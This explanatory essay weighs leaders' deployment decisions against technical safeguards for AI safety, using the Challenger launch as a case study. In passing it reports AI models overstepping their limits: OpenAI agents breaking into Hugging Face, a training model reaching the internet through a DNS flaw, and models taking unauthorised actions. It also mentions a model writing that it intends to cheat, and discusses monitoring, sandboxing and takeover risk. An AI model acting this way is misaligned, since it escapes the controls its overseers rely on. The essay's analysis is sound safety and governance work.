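# How leadership decisions affect the safety of AI deployments

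## What a deployment decision is and how to tell its effect from a safeguard's

The safety of an AI system in use depends partly on technical safeguards, which are measures built into or around the system to prevent harm, and partly on deployment decisions made by the people in charge. Deployment means putting a system to use, either with the public or inside the company that built it. A deployment decision is a choice to release, withhold, limit, continue or withdraw a system, or to switch one of its safeguards on or off. People disagree about how much safeguards and decisions each contribute to safety. A regulator's view on this can affect whether they demand better filters or ask who has the power to stop a launch.

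The effect of a deployment decision is hard to separate from the effect of a safeguard, because people decide which safeguards to build, and those safeguards then change which deployment decisions are safe. Identifying the stage of a model's development or use at which each one enters helps to distinguish them.

### From training to withdrawal

Astra is a useful example because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a good deal about the model while preparing it for release in the summer of 2026.

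A model begins in training, where it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and then to carry out tasks by trial and reward. Engineers build the model and the closed computing environment around it, while managers decide how much the model may access as it learns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. After OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company concluded that its most capable models should train without live internet access. This policy is a decision, and the network barrier that enforces it is a safeguard.

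Testing overlaps with training. Engineers build the tests and run them on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so that the scores reflect what a determined attacker could get out of it. People decide beforehand which scores will count as alarming. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), those scores are only indications. The company considers all the evidence when judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. In August 2026, early results for Astra were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets, with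 little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September further evaluations had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold.

A model may be in use well before any launch. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on OpenAI's account, reports that employees work with new models first and can give them access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. This access raises the risk, and before a launch, outsiders may not know that the model is in use.

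Before a public release, safety staff report on what the model can do and on how well the planned safeguards would contain it, and they estimate the remaining risk. An advisory group of senior staff reads both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions. Executives then approve or reject the recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also commits the company to write down why it accepts the risk that remains and what foreseeable change would undo that reasoning. Test results can inform the decision about how much risk is acceptable, but people have to make it.

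Release usually happens in stages. Engineers build the tools that limit access, such as identity checks, usage caps, or a switch that sends one user in a hundred to the new version. Executives and product managers decide who gets access first and how quickly to extend it to everyone else.

After launch, the company watches for problems, which it may learn of from automated detectors, employees, user complaints, regulators or the press. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a scheme from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which staff agree in advance on "triggers", such as unusual patterns of use, and write a playbook for who does what when one occurs. The last resort is to take the system down or go back to an earlier version. Engineers build the mechanism for reversing a release, and someone decides to use it. The company can reverse a release only while it runs the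 model on its own computers. Once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so the decision to release is in practice final.

### Filters, fine-tuning, monitoring and isolation

A filter, or classifier, is a separate and usually smaller model that scores the danger of what users type or what the main model produces, and blocks anything above a cut-off. A stricter cut-off stops more dangerous requests but also blocks legitimate ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Engineers can measure that trade-off, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

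Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, used here to make the model decline harmful requests. It changes the model itself, so it cannot simply be switched off. However, users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals, and later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken the refusals.

Monitoring means recording what a model and its users do and looking for signs of trouble, either as it happens or afterwards. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes that it intends to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. Monitoring prevents harm only if a person or an automatic mechanism acts on the alarm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at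 about 20%. A company could use that computing power to serve customers instead, so someone has to keep deciding to run the monitoring.

An isolated test environment, or sandbox, lets a model act without affecting anything real. OpenAI describes several nested barriers: limits on what the model may do, virtual machines (simulated computers that separate its work from the real hardware), and a perimeter that cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. OpenAI had decided on isolation, but IT之家 reported that on 20 September 2026 a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

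That last case is a fairly clear technical failure. The opposite extreme would be a filter that worked in every test but that a manager left off to save money. Most real cases fall between the two, typically because a safeguard was running but several people knew it was weak. Classifying those cases requires looking at who knew what and what they had the power to do about it.

### Who makes the decisions

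Executives control the launch date, the budget and the final approval, and they decide who else in the company can say no. They often learn of a danger only from a summary that several people have shortened.

A product manager runs a single product or feature and chooses its default settings, its filter threshold, which customers get it, and whether an update is small enough to skip a full review. Each choice looks minor, but there are many of them. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change to an existing model's conditions of use, such as a major new feature, can require fresh testing. The advisory group settles doubtful cases, but somebody has to notice that a case is doubtful and bring it to the group.

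Staff on call during an incident have only minutes to act, and they rely on the controls and authority others have given them. IT之家 described a system at OpenAI called the Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction from a person or a program. In guidelines of September 2026 for one stage of training, OpenAI proposed an alert that would page an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the pause is automatic, whoever chose its trigger, perhaps weeks earlier, decides when a run stops, instead of the on-call engineer.

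If an engineer hesitates because she has no authority to shut down a profitable product, leadership's earlier decision to deny her that authority is the one that counts. If she has full authority and good information but misreads the alarm, it is hard to blame executives for the harm.

### The three-part test

A decision-level failure is harm that follows a choice made despite a warning, when a feasible alternative would have prevented or reduced it. The definition breaks down into three questions:

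1. Was there a warning?
2. Was there a feasible alternative?
3. Would the alternative have made a difference?

A warning counts only if it concerned the kind of harm that later occurred and came early enough for someone to act on it. A bad test result, an expert's objection or an earlier incident of the same kind counts, but a general worry that AI is risky doesn't. The warning must also have reached someone who could act on it or whose job was to pass it on. If a middle manager didn't pass it on, the failure belongs at that manager's level, unless executives had made it clear that they didn't want to hear such warnings.

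An alternative is feasible if the decision-maker could have taken it at the time, with the means available and a burden proportionate to the danger they had been warned about. Without some such limit, the test would be useless, because never releasing anything would have prevented every harm, and critics do object that one can redescribe any fault as a decision. Typical alternatives are a short delay, a narrower release, or an existing safeguard. Withholding the system entirely can also qualify if the warning was serious enough.

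The hardest thing to establish is usually whether the alternative would have made a difference. It wasn't tried at the time, so the answer is often only "probably". The best evidence comes from tests with the fix in place, from rivals that took the other course, or from what happened when the company finally took it.

This test resembles the law of negligence, which deals with harm from carelessness. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger. The question about warnings is narrower because it depends on what information people actually had. A company that avoids testing its product may therefore receive no warning and pass the test, even though a court might well find it negligent. Applying the same three questions to the company's earlier decision not to test partly fixes this weakness.

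The question about alternatives resembles a rule in product liability law. A draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires an injured person to show that a practical alternative design was available and would have reduced or prevented the harm (quoted in notes to a New Jersey Courts model jury instruction). Henderson and Twerski, who helped draft the requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American case law, though it applies to most design claims, not all. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of the states have dropped or restricted an older test, which asks whether a product was as safe as consumers expect, in favour of weighing risks against benefits.

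The legal counterpart to asking whether a decision made a difference is but-for causation, which asks whether the injury would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. In *Clements v. Clements*, quoted in UBC Wiki's *Torts/Causation in fact*, the Supreme Court of Canada told trial judges to take a "robust and pragmatic approach" and not to insist on scientific proof. That standard seems about right for AI incidents, because nobody can rerun the launch with a different decision.

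But-for reasoning goes wrong in one situation that AI companies could easily produce. Suppose an executive skips a safety test that would have passed the model anyway because of a bug, and the model then causes harm. Neither running the test nor fixing the bug would have prevented the harm by itself, yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing went wrong. Courts have dealt with joint causes by asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, as Open Casebook's *Cyr v. Adamar Associates Ltd. Partnership* explains. It would be fair to say that the executive's decision contributed to the harm but was not decisive.

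### Two invented cases

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A week before launch, testers tell the head of the product in writing that the chatbot sometimes gives adult doses when a parent asks about a child. The engineers have a filter that sends such questions to a pharmacist. It caught nearly all of them in trials, but installing it would take two more weeks. She launches on schedule without it. A month later, a parent follows one of these answers and a child falls ill. The head of the product had been warned about exactly this danger, a two-week delay was feasible, and the filter would very probably have caught the question, so the case meets every condition of the test for a decision-level failure.

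In a variant of this case, everything is the same up to the launch, including the testers' note and her decision to ignore it. This time no child is hurt, but the chatbot tells an adult that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't. The testers had warned about a different danger, and none of them had seen an error of this kind. Delaying the launch would only have postponed the error, because the engineers would have spent the two weeks installing the child-dose filter, which would have let the answer through. The case therefore fails the test. The fault lies in the chatbot and in tests that didn't cover drug combinations.

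The product head behaved the same way both times, and many people would say she is responsible both times. They may be right, since a person can be answerable for an outcome because of her role, a promise, or recklessness that happened to do no damage. The question here, though, is whether her choice made the difference, and in the second case it did not, however badly she behaved. The two questions are easily confused because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes, the law uses causation to attribute responsibility. Firing her might be just in both cases, but a more cautious successor who waited for the filter would have prevented only the harm to the child.

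## Arguments that leaders' decisions matter more than safeguards, and the objections

The three-part test applies to one case at a time. Some people claim more broadly that leaders' decisions generally affect the safety of a deployed system more than the quality of its safeguards does. "Leaders" here includes executives, product managers and government officials with the power to release or stop a system. The four main arguments for this claim vary in strength.

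### Leaders decide whether a safeguard runs

The simplest argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safeguard protects people only if it exists and is running.
2. It exists only if somebody gave engineers the time, money and computing power to build it, and it runs only while somebody leaves it on and keeps paying for it.
3. Leaders control the budget, the deadline, the threshold and the switch.
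4. So a leader can undo almost any safeguard, while a safeguard can rarely undo a leader's decision.

The premises are hard to deny, and OpenAI's costly new monitoring is a good example of the second.

Leaders also affect safety without giving any orders. The psychologist James Reason, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, blames routine rule-breaking partly on clumsy procedures and partly on an environment that rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. He compares it to the muddy tracks people make across a city park when they take the shortest route instead of the architect's paths. If an AI company promotes people for shipping on time and never asks whether they finished the safety review, some will skip it.

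Terren argues in *Beyond Safe Models* (2025) that even a technically sound model can cause harm when the institution using it has bad incentives or weak oversight. One of his examples is the recommendation systems of social media platforms, which kept people engaged, as their builders wanted, but also amplified polarisation and misinformation. This example supports him, because no bug fix would solve the problem if a company wants engagement above everything else. His other example, a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, is weaker. Terren says the tool inherited its bias from past hiring decisions and went into use without meaningful oversight, but an engineer could just as well say that it learned the wrong thing from its data and that a better test would have caught it.

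The main objection to this argument is that anyone can redescribe a technical fault as a decision. If a filter misses a request, they can blame whoever chose to launch with that filter. They can also redescribe the DNS flaw that let one of OpenAI's models reach the internet as a decision to train on a network that nobody had checked thoroughly enough. If every fault counts as a decision, the claim that decisions matter more than safeguards is trivially true.

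Accident investigators faced this problem long before AI, because every cause has a cause of its own and they must choose where to stop. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that they typically stopped at someone close to the event, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver, and called that person's error the root cause. Industry then put great effort into training and safety campaigns, and researchers tried to catalogue human errors, in his view without significant success. Stopping at the chief executive could be the same mistake, because the company might fire someone and leave the faulty network setting in place.

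Defenders of the argument can reply that investigators should have a reason for stopping where they do. Under the three-part test, they stop at a choice that someone made despite a warning and with a feasible alternative. The DNS problem therefore remains a technical failure unless somebody had warned OpenAI about it. With this reply, the argument no longer covers every kind of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similarly limited claim. It distinguishes harm from an AI system acting on its own, from human misuse, from organisational failure and from competition between developers, and suggests only that the last two may depend more on deployment decisions and incentives. The analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how much more.

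### Why nobody can divide the blame into percentages

Safety can't be divided into a share due to leaders' decisions and a share due to safeguards, such as 70% and 30%, although the claim that decisions "matter more" suggests it can. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose a chatbot would receive 1,000 harmful requests a day, and its filter stops 95% of them. A leader can launch with the filter on, launch with it off, or delay the launch. The table gives the number of harmful answers that reach users each day, with two worse filters for comparison.

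| | Launch, filter on | Launch, filter off | Launch delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 95% | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Filter stops 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Filter stops nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Suppose the engineers build the 95% filter and the leader turns it on, stopping 950 harmful answers a day. None would have been stopped without both the engineers' work and her decision, so each made a difference of 950. The credit adds up to 1,900, twice the number of answers stopped. Blame can be overcounted in the same way. If she launches with the filter off, 1,000 harmful answers get out each day. Turning the filter on would have prevented 950 of them and delaying the launch would have prevented all 1,000, so her two failures add up to 1,950 preventable answers when only 1,000 got out.

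The trouble comes from multiplication. The daily harm is

1,000 × L × (1 − S × E),

where L is 1 if the chatbot is live and 0 if it isn't, S is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if it's off, and E is the fraction of harmful requests the filter stops. How much difference a change in S makes depends on L and E. If causes simply added up, there would be no difficulty. Suppose one team's filter stops 600 requests about weapons, another team's stops 350 about hacking, and neither affects the other. Then the two teams' shares are 600 and 350.

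The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about nature and nurture in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), arguing that it is absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings. He compared this to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count how many each has laid. But if one man only prepares the mortar that the other builds with, nobody can work out who contributed more by measuring the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall.

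Scientists often try to get around this by asking what explains the variation among many cases, but the answer depends on which cases they look at. If every company in a group owns the 95% filter but only half have it switched on, each lets out either 50 or 1,000 harmful answers a day, and leaders' decisions explain the entire difference. If every company keeps its filter on, but half have the 95% filter and half have the 50% one, each lets out either 50 or 500, and the quality of the filter explains the entire difference. The technology works identically in both groups. Any measured effect of safeguards across real companies likewise depends on which companies are studied.

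Lewontin also showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. For example, two companies might have a filter that blocks 95% of harmful answers and two a filter that blocks 50%, with one company in each pair leaving its filter off. The companies with their filters on let out 50 and 500 harmful answers a day, and the other two let out 1,000 each. If all four get the better filter but nobody changes whether it is on, the first two let out 50 each and the other two still let out 1,000 each. The average falls from about 638 to 525, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the companies differ, rises from about 396 to 475. The philosopher Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, also concludes that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure the strength of a cause.

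Asking how much a particular change would achieve from the current starting point still makes sense. With the 95% filter, improving it to 99% would stop another 40 harmful answers a day, while switching it off would let through another 950. A one-day delay would stop 50 but deprive everyone else of the chatbot for a day. The leader can do far more harm here than the engineers can do further good, but only because the engineers' filter already blocks most harmful answers. With the 50% filter, the effects are nearly equal, since switching it off would let through another 500 and improving it to 95% would stop another 450.

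### Warnings before accidents

Another argument comes from the history of accidents. Inquiries repeatedly find that someone saw the danger beforehand, as they did after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. If a specific warning reached someone with the power to act, and the organisation had a way to act, such as postponing a launch, then it had the knowledge it needed but was unwilling to use it. On this view, better decisions would have saved more lives than better technology.

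However, inquiries start from accidents, so they collect the warnings that came true. Suppose an organisation receives 200 written warnings in a year and has two accidents, each of which followed a warning. Both inquiries will report, correctly, that someone had warned. But a manager who picked up one of those 200 warnings at random had only a 1 in 100 chance of holding one that an accident would follow. (Some of the other 198 may have prevented accidents because somebody acted on them, and no inquiry would record that either.)

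Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) reports experiments in which students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some read only the description, while others were also told that one of four possible outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For a British victory, the average estimate rose from 34% to 57%. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, so hindsight is especially likely to distort judgments of accidents, most of which seem unlikely beforehand.

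The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats than did students who believed the Gurkas had won. A committee that reads old memos after a disaster is in much the same position. Trying to ignore the outcome doesn't seem to help much. In a later experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In *Hindsight bias* he credits Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander for missing signals that noise had obscured before the attack.

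FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Both failures came from studies that also looked at depressive symptoms. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

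Some warnings were clear at the time, though. If an engineer whose job is to judge a danger names it in a dated memo to the person making the decision, nobody needs hindsight to understand the warning. An investigator can also copy Fischhoff's design by giving the file to experts who don't know what happened and asking what they would have done. If most of them say they would have stopped the launch, hindsight can't explain the verdict.

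The people who received the warning may still have had an understandable reason to discount it. Repeated departures from a safety norm can come to seem acceptable because no disaster has followed, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Discounting the warning is still a decision, even if this process explains it. But the accident record can show only that leaders sometimes ignore good warnings, not how often they do, because nobody has counted the good warnings that leaders acted on.

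### Problems that leaders can't see

Both arguments so far concern dangers that somebody in the organisation knew about. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, considers dangers that leaders may not recognise. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well deploy it with an illegible one. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

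Suppose a model has a visible flaw that needs two years of work and a hidden one that needs four. Its developer will release it as soon as the visible flaw is fixed, so researchers have two years to work on the hidden one. If the company hires more safety researchers and they fix the visible flaw in one year, the model comes out a year earlier and is more dangerous, because the hidden flaw has had one year of work instead of two.

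Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists his own examples, including the concentration of power that could follow once AI makes very large organisations more efficient, the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy to help with safety research, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Testers can include a jailbreak rate in a launch report, but it's hard to imagine a similar measure for any of these problems. Dai admits to some hopelessness about making all of them clear to the people who matter.

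His post drew a lot of criticism, much of it aimed at the premise that leaders hold back when they see an open problem. One commenter called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because unsolved problems are plainly visible now and development continues. The same commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would lead companies to deploy even a system with a demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Others thought it perverse to cut back on good work because someone else might respond badly to it. Dai also reports the researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving the visible problems of current models may build the skill needed to solve the hidden ones.

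If the halt assumption is false, the case for Dai's advice to researchers is much weaker, because fixing a visible flaw can't speed up a release that would have happened anyway. But if leaders deploy despite dangers they can see, their decisions matter at least as much as they would if the dangers were hidden, provided the leaders could have decided otherwise.

### Competition between companies

Many people in the industry object that a company that delays a dangerous system loses customers, staff and investors to a rival, and the system reaches the public anyway. If they're right, delaying would have made no difference, and the case fails the three-part test.

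The chatbot example shows when this holds. Suppose all its users go to a rival on the day the launch slips. If the rival's filter is just as good, 50 harmful answers still get out. If the rival has no filter, 1,000 get out, and the careful company has made things worse by waiting. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff hold a similar theory, that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, so they had better get there first. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, gave commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as the reasons companies keep building. Marks also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, which is evidence against the idea that leaders can't see the danger.

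The obvious solution is for everyone to slow down together, and in 2026 people inside the companies began asking for that. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. According to Nolan, he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules that would hold every company to a more careful pace. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported these appeals alongside the US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

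A little suspicion of the appeals is reasonable. OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a little over a week before Pachocki's essay. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Such lobbying has contributed to the competition OpenAI complains about, because the rules would apply to its competitors too.

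Competition also limits some decisions much more than others. It makes a long delay expensive, but has far less effect on whether a manager reads a test report or leaves on a filter that already works. Limited pauses are possible too, since both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Where competition does prevent a company from slowing down alone, the power to slow down lies with governments or with several companies acting together. Bessent's refusal to pause is also a leader's decision, and a better filter would not have changed it.

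### Delay, cost and safeguards that don't exist yet

The last argument concerns future systems that might be capable of taking control away from people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made it in a 2025 post that compared plans labelled A to D. He argued that making such systems safe takes time and money, and that leaders decide how much of each to give up. Two companies with the same technical knowledge could therefore run very different risks. If a thorough check for hidden aims takes six months, a company whose leaders will accept only a three-week delay can't complete it, however good its researchers are.

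The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a situation, Plan C, in which leaders are willing to slow down for a matter of months. They could pause early, when developers might not be able to control anything smarter, or pause at a higher level of capability, which probably means a substantial risk of AI takeover on the way. The roadmap recommends accepting some of that early risk because doing so leaves more time to make the eventual handoff of work from people to AI systems safe. It allows that a company with a large lead over its rivals might want to slow down differently.

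Nobody can check these judgements against experience, since no such handoff has taken place. The argument depends on how far the risk would fall if leaders waited another year, and the best-known estimates of the danger don't measure that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

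A more basic objection is that leaders can't choose to use a safeguard that doesn't exist. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks described the available techniques as only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A leader with unlimited money and patience could fund research for years and still not have a safeguard that works. This corresponds to the row in the chatbot example where switching on the filter makes no difference because it stops nothing.

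When no safeguard works, the only protection left is the leader's decision not to launch. In that sense, the objection makes her decision more important. But a delay protects people only as long as someone keeps renewing it, despite pressure from rivals, investors and perhaps a new chief executive. If researchers find a safeguard that works, even a company with reckless leaders might adopt it, provided it is cheap enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will help find one. Pausing too early could therefore mean losing some of that help, but leaders who press on will have built a more dangerous system with nothing to contain it if the models don't help as hoped.

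## Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

Writers on AI safety often compare AI companies to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and to Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. Inquiries into both cases recorded who knew what and when, so the three-part test is easier to apply to them than to most cases. It is less certain that the comparison with AI companies is sound.

### Challenger's O-rings

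Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's official *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the accident to a leaking joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint between segments were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup for the first.

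Engineers doubted the joint before the shuttle flew. A 1977 test by Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, showed the joint opening under pressure when its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He and his branch chief objected again in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work, so one failed ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

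The damage got worse over the following flights, and managers kept finding reasons to accept it.

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged a first ring in each booster | Thiokol calculated that erosion couldn't exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
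| January 1985, the coldest launch so far at 53°F (12°C) | Soot got past first rings in both boosters, and heat reached a second ring | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The April damage was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed that the first ring would seal. This one hadn't, and the leak check before launch had been too gentle to reveal the fault. Marshall used a stronger check from then on. But engineers already knew that the stronger check could blow holes in the protective putty, through which jets of gas reached the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints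 between segments. After Marshall adopted the stronger check for those joints, six of the next fifteen did.

Thiokol's bench tests in 1985 suggested that cold made the problem worse. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that a failure in a joint between segments could cost lives. In August Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix.

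### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the night was about 22°F (−6°C). In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy disputed Thiokol's reading of the data. George Hardy, another Marshall manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

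Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. Boisjoly said that Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend launching.

Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. Lund told the Rogers Commission that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. Boisjoly had no figure for the extra risk, and soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's evidence was enough to stop the launch only if doubt counted against launching.

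The managers also looked only at flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. Rings in the joints between segments were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The stronger leak check doesn't explain the pattern either. Among the 15 flights that had it, all four cold ones and two of the eleven warm ones had damage. These figures existed on 27 January, although it is easier to know which comparison to make in hindsight.

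At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke by phone with Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the risk that bad weather would stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He didn't mention the O-rings, an issue he considered settled at his level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, never heard about Thiokol's objection either, and testified that he would not have launched if he had.

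Challenger meets all three conditions for a decision-level failure. The warning named the part and the cause, it reached people who could stop the launch, and waiting for warmer weather was feasible. Mulloy testified that he may have said a 53°F rule could hold up the launch until April, but all 24 earlier launches would have satisfied that rule. Waiting would very probably have saved this crew, but the joint would have remained unsafe for later crews without a redesign.

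### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's verdict was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. On the harshest reading, they knowingly risked seven lives.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the idea of the normalisation of deviance, Diane Vaughan rejected the picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who break a safety rule whenever they expect to gain from it. As Barkett, Graham and colleagues summarise her account in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Each safe flight with damaged O-rings had made the damage seem more normal to them.

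Most of the record supports Vaughan's account. Both engineers and managers at Thiokol had written justifications for flying, and Boisjoly himself told the Commission that he had been comfortable with launches in ordinary temperatures. Mulloy entered the April 1985 damage in NASA's formal system, which someone knowingly gambling would be unlikely to do. The last few months fit her account less well. In December 1985 a Thiokol manager recommended closing the O-ring problem in NASA's records, although nobody had solved it. He told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

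The three-part test gives the same result on either view because the managers' sincerity isn't one of its criteria. But the remedy depends on whether they were sincere, because a threat of punishment won't deter someone who thinks the launch is safe.

### Managers who were lucky

Vaughan's account relies on people treating lucky escapes as successes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this with students, NASA employees and NASA contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by luck. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

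In further experiments, all the participants received information about the chance of failure, but only some also read about an earlier near miss. Those who did were more likely to choose a risky option. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

A run of successes is some evidence of safety, though often very little, so Barkett and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they call the inference from past success to safety "logically invalid". If every shuttle launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 launches without one. O-ring damage on some of the actual flights was also evidence of danger, and counting those flights only as successes ignored the most useful information.

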